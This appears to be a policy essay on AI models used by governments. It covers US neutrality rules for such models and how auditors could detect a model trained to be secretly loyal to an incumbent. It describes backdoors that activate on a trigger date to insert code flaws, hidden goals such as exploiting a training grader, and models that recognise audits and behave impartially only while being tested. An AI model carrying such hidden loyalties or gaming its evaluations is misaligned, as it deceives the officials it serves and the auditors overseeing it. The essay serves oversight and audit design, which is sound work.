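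The order's definition of an ideological model is a bigger problem for anyone worried about incumbents. It lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make a model ideological, and gives no examples from the right. Suppose an official asks a model why two groups of workers earn different amounts, and the answer mentions research on unconscious bias along with education and working hours. Reviewers could sincerely disagree about whether that answer is an accurate summary or dogma, and they work for agencies whose heads usually answer to the president.

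GSA's final clause lets the government test models for bias, accuracy, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", as well as for anything else it decides to check. The June draft would have required the government to show a vendor the tests only if it used the results against that vendor. As with Colombia's secret formula, withholding the tests makes them harder to cheat but stops outsiders from checking whether they are fair. Utah's legislature wrote a test for its own electoral map into law, and critics could not have shown that the test was biased without being able to read it.

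A vendor might also tilt its model towards the administration without being asked, to avoid losing business. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), GSA removed Anthropic from its contract programmes after the president and the Pentagon decided to designate the company a supply chain risk. That dispute was partly about whether the government could use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, not about political neutrality, but it showed other vendors that they could lose government business if they quarrelled with the administration.

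The rules also barely address slant that the government adds itself. They are aimed mainly at vendors, and the guidance lists "customizable system instructions" among the features an agency may look for in a model. If an agency used such instructions to tell a model to present the president's policies favourably, the vendor would have done nothing wrong, and the guidance does not require the agency to disclose the instructions. Outsiders could not use the order to sue either, because it states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government.

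Even an honest test for partisan slant could miss tuning that helps incumbents. A model instructed to recommend more stimulus in the year before an election would help whichever party was in office, even if it treated Democrats and Republicans identically.

The budget office's guidance expires in December 2027, eleven months before the next presidential election. The office's director, whom the president appoints, can extend it.

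## Testing government AI assistants for secret loyalties

Grok's February instruction was a line of text that the chatbot could print. When somebody has instead trained a preference into a model's weights, an auditor has to infer from the model's answers, weights or training data whether the preference exists and whom it serves.

In *AI Integrity*, a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish three kinds of planted behaviour. They worry least about a general political slant, because evaluators can find one by asking about enough sensitive topics. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a phrase or a date, so it can stay dormant throughout an evaluation. A secret loyalty is a trained disposition to serve one actor while hiding this from others entitled to know. It needs no trigger, since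 almost any task may offer a chance to help that actor.

In a finance ministry, a model with a general slant might favour tax cuts whoever was in office, while a model with a backdoor might favour them only when the briefing mentioned an election within a year. Such a trigger is plausible. In a 2024 experiment described by Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, models wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. A paired test that varied the election date would have a good chance of catching such a trigger. A model loyal to the president would favour whatever helped the president, which might mean supporting a tax cut in one memo and saying little about a hospital scandal in the next.

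Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term "sophisticated secret loyalty" for a model that can scheme, meaning it can plan how to serve its favoured actor and adapt to avoid detection. They judged that models could not yet do this but might soon. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper by machine-learning researchers, uses a broader definition. It requires only that a model's outputs advance a particular actor's interests and that nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. The broader definition is more useful for thinking about incumbents, because a model can favour them without scheming, for example by putting one option at the top of a list.

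### What a loyalty would look like in a memo

Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. Much of this work is routine, such as the background research, memo drafts, bill summaries and first replies to letters that Dillingham and colleagues mention. But even in routine work, an assistant has to choose which option to list first when an adviser asks for several, and which evidence to leave out when it summarizes the evidence.

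Suppose a subsidy for household energy bills expires in September, with an election in November, and an adviser asks an AI assistant for a two-page memo on what to do. An even-handed memo might set out three options with their costs: letting the subsidy end, keeping it for poor households, or extending it to everyone until January. It would mention that most of the money from a full extension would go to people who can afford their bills.

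A model loyal to the incumbent might list the full extension first, cite a survey about hardship but leave out the study of who receives the money, and call the extra debt "manageable". Every sentence could be defensible, and a human adviser could have written the same memo in good faith.

Even twenty memos would prove very little about whether an AI assistant is secretly loyal to the incumbent. Suppose that a neutral model puts the option that most helps the incumbent first in 50% of two-option memos, and a loyal one does so in 60%. In twenty memos, they would do so 10 and 12 times on average, and the neutral model would reach 12 or more about a quarter of the time by chance. Yet across 10,000 memos a year, the loyal model would put that option first about 1,000 more times than the neutral one.

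With the same error rates as in the earlier calculation for the stimulus tool, the number of runs an auditor needs for each version of a paired test is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1-p_0)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.49}{0.01} \approx 384$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the two shares, 0.5 and 0.6. Running the tool that often is easy. The harder problem is deciding what to ask.

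### An audit with a planted goal

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to audit it without telling them what the goal was. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the goal. The fourth team could only question the model, and it failed. Dillingham and colleagues point out that most outside auditors can also only ask questions.

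The goal, which was unrelated to politics, was to get high scores from the automated grader used in the model's training, even by exploiting the grader's supposed mistakes. One of these was giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. A team that could only ask the model questions might have noticed chocolate in an unlikely dish, but would have had to guess why it was there. Access to the training data probably mattered so much because a team could search it and find text that explained the oddity.

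One team's failure is weak evidence, since the team may have been unlucky or less skilled. But Banerjee and Aarne reach a similar conclusion from other research. They think questioning alone is unlikely to uncover a backdoor or a sophisticated loyalty, and report that examining a model's weights often reveals backdoors that questioning misses.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, May 2026) found that questioning a model from the outside rarely exposed a secret loyalty to a politician. Questioning worked better when auditors knew whom to suspect, and inspecting the training data worked better still.

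Inspecting training data also has limits. A large model learns from trillions of words or fragments of words, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that some harmful examples get past even a filter that has been given a description of what to find. Many governments could not inspect all the data anyway. A ministry that uses a model on a company's servers normally has access to neither the weights nor the training data. One that runs an openly available model, as Switzerland does, can inspect the weights but usually not all the training data.

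### Starting with a list of suspects

The teams in the 2025 exercise had to find a goal that could have been almost anything. An auditor looking for favour to incumbents has a much narrower task, because there are few plausible beneficiaries. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee estimates that about 25 people worldwide are high-priority suspects for a dangerous loyalty, mainly senior officials and the heads of AI companies. Adding all technical staff with access to training would raise the number to between 500 and 2,000.

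For one government's assistant, the list could be shorter still: the head of government, the ruling party, the minister in charge of the department, a likely successor and perhaps the supplier's owner. The auditor can then run the same request with different people in office and see whether the advice changes. These invented figures show how often three models would put the option that most helped the office-holder first:

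| | President in office | Party colleague in office | Opponent in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral model | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model slanted towards the president's party | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Model loyal to the president | 60% | 50% | 50% |

Including the party colleague lets the auditor tell the slanted model from the loyal one. If the auditor had compared the president only with an opponent, both models would have favoured the president.

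A short list also reduces false alarms. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an auditor who tests 25 names on an innocent model should expect one or two to look suspicious. With 2,000 names, the expected number is 100. Keeping the chance of any false alarm across the whole list at 5% requires a stricter standard for each name, which takes more runs. In the memo example, 25 names would need about 760 runs each, or 19,000 in total, not counting the comparison runs. For 2,000 names, the total would be around 2.5 million.

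Swapping the politician's name in a briefing can change a model's advice for good reasons. For example, a president with a majority in parliament can pass bills that other presidents can't, and the model should take that into account. The auditor therefore has to state such facts in the briefing and keep them fixed when changing the name. The model's training data also shows who has held office, so the model may treat a briefing that names someone else as president as fiction. Invented politicians avoid some of these problems, but they are useful only for comparison because a model can't be loyal to someone it has never encountered.

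The loyalty might also be to an office or a party instead of a person. A model that favoured whoever was president would pass every test that swapped one president for another. To catch it, the auditor would have to compare the advice it gives the president with the advice it gives an opposition leader on a question where both have the same powers, such as how to present a record to voters.

Banerjee also suggests giving models from several companies the same problem and having them verify each other's work. A person who had corrupted one company's model probably wouldn't have corrupted the others, so a hidden loyalty should show up as a disagreement between models. This makes sense as a check against a rogue executive or a foreign spy, but it is less reassuring against a national government that buys from all the companies and regulates them, because it could press them all in the same direction.

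### The evaluators' conflict of interest

Dillingham and colleagues, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, argue that the United States has put the wrong people in charge of checking AI models for secret loyalties. The bodies best placed to test advanced models for the government include the National Security Agency (NSA) and a small centre in the Commerce Department. Both belong to the executive branch, so they have much less reason to search for a loyalty to the president than for one to China or to a model's developer.

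The executive also has a great deal of power over the companies because it awards their contracts, licenses exports of the chips they depend on and brings antitrust cases. FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a second version of the argument, adds that security approvals determine which products agencies may buy. As with the neutrality rules, a company might do what officials want before they ask. The access that lets a government check a model for loyalties would also let it influence how the model behaves.

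Both versions cite the Biden administration's pressure on social networks to remove posts it considered misinformation. A district court and an appeals court found that this was probably unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed those rulings because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, without deciding whether the pressure had been lawful. This example involves a different kind of company and a different party in power, which supports the view that whichever party holds office will be tempted to pressure companies.

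The conflict of interest worsened in 2026. In June, Trump ordered an NSA-led group to design a process in which companies voluntarily give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the White House decided to keep the criteria secret, and that officials reportedly told the Commerce Department's centre to stop publishing its assessments. That summer, an export control order shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for nineteen days. The White House finished the testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

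The centre itself is weak. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre has a budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It lost one director within days of hiring him in April and the next within months. Two former officials said the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. Some people welcome the arrangement because it could bring the centre more attention and money.

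None of this shows that anyone has tried to plant a loyalty. The June order is about security, and there are good reasons to keep some test methods secret. FAI accepts that any administration should review the models it uses and may have views on how they behave. The executive's power over companies also has limits. The legal think tank LawAI notes that in March 2026 a federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in its dispute with the Defense Department over being labelled a supply chain risk. But a company can challenge an open threat in court much more easily than a hint about what would please the people awarding a contract.

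### Who could check instead

Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to create its own evaluator, either within an existing congressional agency or by reviving its Office of Technology Assessment. FAI suggests the Government Accountability Office, which already audits federal spending for Congress. The evaluator would have a legal right to test models used in government and would publish its results where possible. Brazil's audit court, which found the late payments of 2014, is a rough precedent for an auditor outside the executive branch.

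An evaluator that answers to Congress would still answer to politicians. A majority from the president's party may prefer that it not look for secret loyalties, while an opposition majority, which Congress will have from January 2027, may want it to find some. Members of Congress are incumbents too, and their offices use the same commercial assistants for drafting. Giving the evaluator's head a fixed term and requiring the same tests every year, whichever party is in charge, would reduce these problems but not remove them.

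The main bills before Congress do not follow this model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three and find that all would put a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department. One would place government evaluators inside the companies, and the other two would rely on independent verifiers. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes outside auditors who would need a licence from the Commerce Department's existing centre. These arrangements may work well for testing dangerous capabilities, where the president has no obvious reason to want a bad test, but they would not remove the conflict of interest in testing for loyalty to the president.

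Independent researchers can test models that a good part of the government uses without waiting for a law, because many officials use the same commercial products as the public. Dillingham and colleagues add that if audits were regular, people would be more likely to notice if someone later shut the auditors out. They also think companies might cooperate out of self-interest, since a company under pressure to plant a loyalty could truthfully reply that auditors would find it. On present evidence, that reply would be convincing only if the auditors could inspect the weights and the training data.

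An auditor's independence also depends partly on who hires it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI companies still select the firms that assess them, and it proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. In early December, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The agreement is not binding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). An auditor hired to monitor safety would also have no particular reason to compare the advice given to the president with the advice given to an opponent.

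Outside auditors have the least access to the most secret government systems. Guariglia (2026), in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, told Congress on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, that secrecy keeps independent auditors from seeing the training data and uses of government surveillance tools. Finding no secret loyalties in a public chatbot would not show whether those tools have any.

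Better records would help every kind of auditor. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that companies log where training data came from and every change they make to it, and that more than one person approve each new model before release. The logs should show who approved the model, what tests it passed and how it was meant to behave. An investigator who found a suspicious bias could then trace it to a date, a batch of data and the people who approved the model.

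Keeping a complete record of a model's training, with its full state saved at every step, would take enormous amounts of storage. An auditor can't simply repeat the training and compare the results, because repeating it doesn't produce exactly the same model. Senior executives can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need, so someone outside the company would have to hold a copy of the records, as with a ministry's logs.

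Disclosure rules are a cheaper partial remedy. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that Congress could make companies publish how they intend their models to behave without prescribing a political slant. A company that had planted a secret loyalty would leave it out, but auditors could compare the model's behaviour with a public commitment, and the company would find it harder to defend a discrepancy as a design choice.

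Staff can provide direct evidence of who asked for a change and why, which no test can. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft bill includes whistleblower protections. To help expose political loyalties, these protections would have to cover contractors as well as employees, and let them take confidential material to someone outside the executive. Otherwise, a person who found a slanted government model might be able to report it only to the officials who had ordered it.

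### How seriously to take the threat

Nobody has publicly documented a secret loyalty to an incumbent in a model that a government uses. The researchers most worried about secret loyalties mostly focus on other attackers. Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely, followed by company insiders and terrorists. An incumbent who wants flattering advice also has easier ways to get it, such as rewriting a system prompt or appointing loyal advisers.

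The lack of known cases offers limited reassurance because, according to Dillingham and colleagues, no independent party audits government models for loyalties to the executive. Questioning a model from outside would probably miss such a loyalty anyway. Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions show that a widely used model can defer to a particular person even though, by the company's account, nobody intended it. It seems reasonable to treat a planted loyalty as unlikely but worth a cheap test, and to save the expensive inspections for models that many officials rely on.

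Sceptics can also point out that a large conspiracy is improbable because so many people would have to stay silent. Large teams build these models, staff move between companies, and one leaked message could end careers. The risk of a leak is probably the best protection at present, but a small group might be enough. Banerjee and Aarne note that junior engineers have direct access to training and face less scrutiny than executives, while executives can override the controls. If xAI's account is right, one employee added Grok's February instruction without asking anyone.

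People who know about a manipulation don't always tell the public, either. Brazilian Treasury staff warned their superiors about the late payments in 2013, but the delays continued through the election year. As AI systems do more of the work of training new models, fewer people may need to be involved. Banerjee thinks this gives investigators an advantage, because anyone who used such a system to plant a loyalty would have to tell it what to do, and the company could record the instructions.

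Banerjee and Aarne warn that government assessments of bias are easily politicised because people disagree about what counts as neutral. For example, an opposition that controlled the evaluator could choose questions on which almost any honest answer would seem to favour the president, then publish the results just before an election.

Testing an assistant for loyalty takes less political judgement than testing it for neutrality. The auditor can check whether its advice on a subsidy changes when a different person stands to gain, without deciding whether the subsidy is a good idea. Choosing the names and questions still takes judgement, so both parties could agree on them in advance, and the auditor could publish all the results instead of a selection. Politicians could still argue about the findings, but other people would be able to rerun the tests.

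The most difficult objection is that language models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Such a model might behave impartially during an audit but not when a minister uses it. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help, since the model would pass them all.

Auditors can make tests look more like ordinary work. If a ministry keeps logs, auditors can take real requests from them, change only the name of the person who would benefit, and mix the altered requests with normal traffic. They can also compare a model's answers in tests with its advice in similar real cases, though the cases are never identical. Neither method is certain to work on a capable model, which may detect the altered requests, particularly when the new name contradicts what it has learned about who is in office.

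Inspecting the training data and the records of changes avoids this problem, because those files stay the same whether or not the model recognises a test. This gives auditors another reason to insist on access, even though data inspection can miss well-disguised examples. If auditors without that access question a model and find no favouritism, they can report only that their tests didn't detect any.
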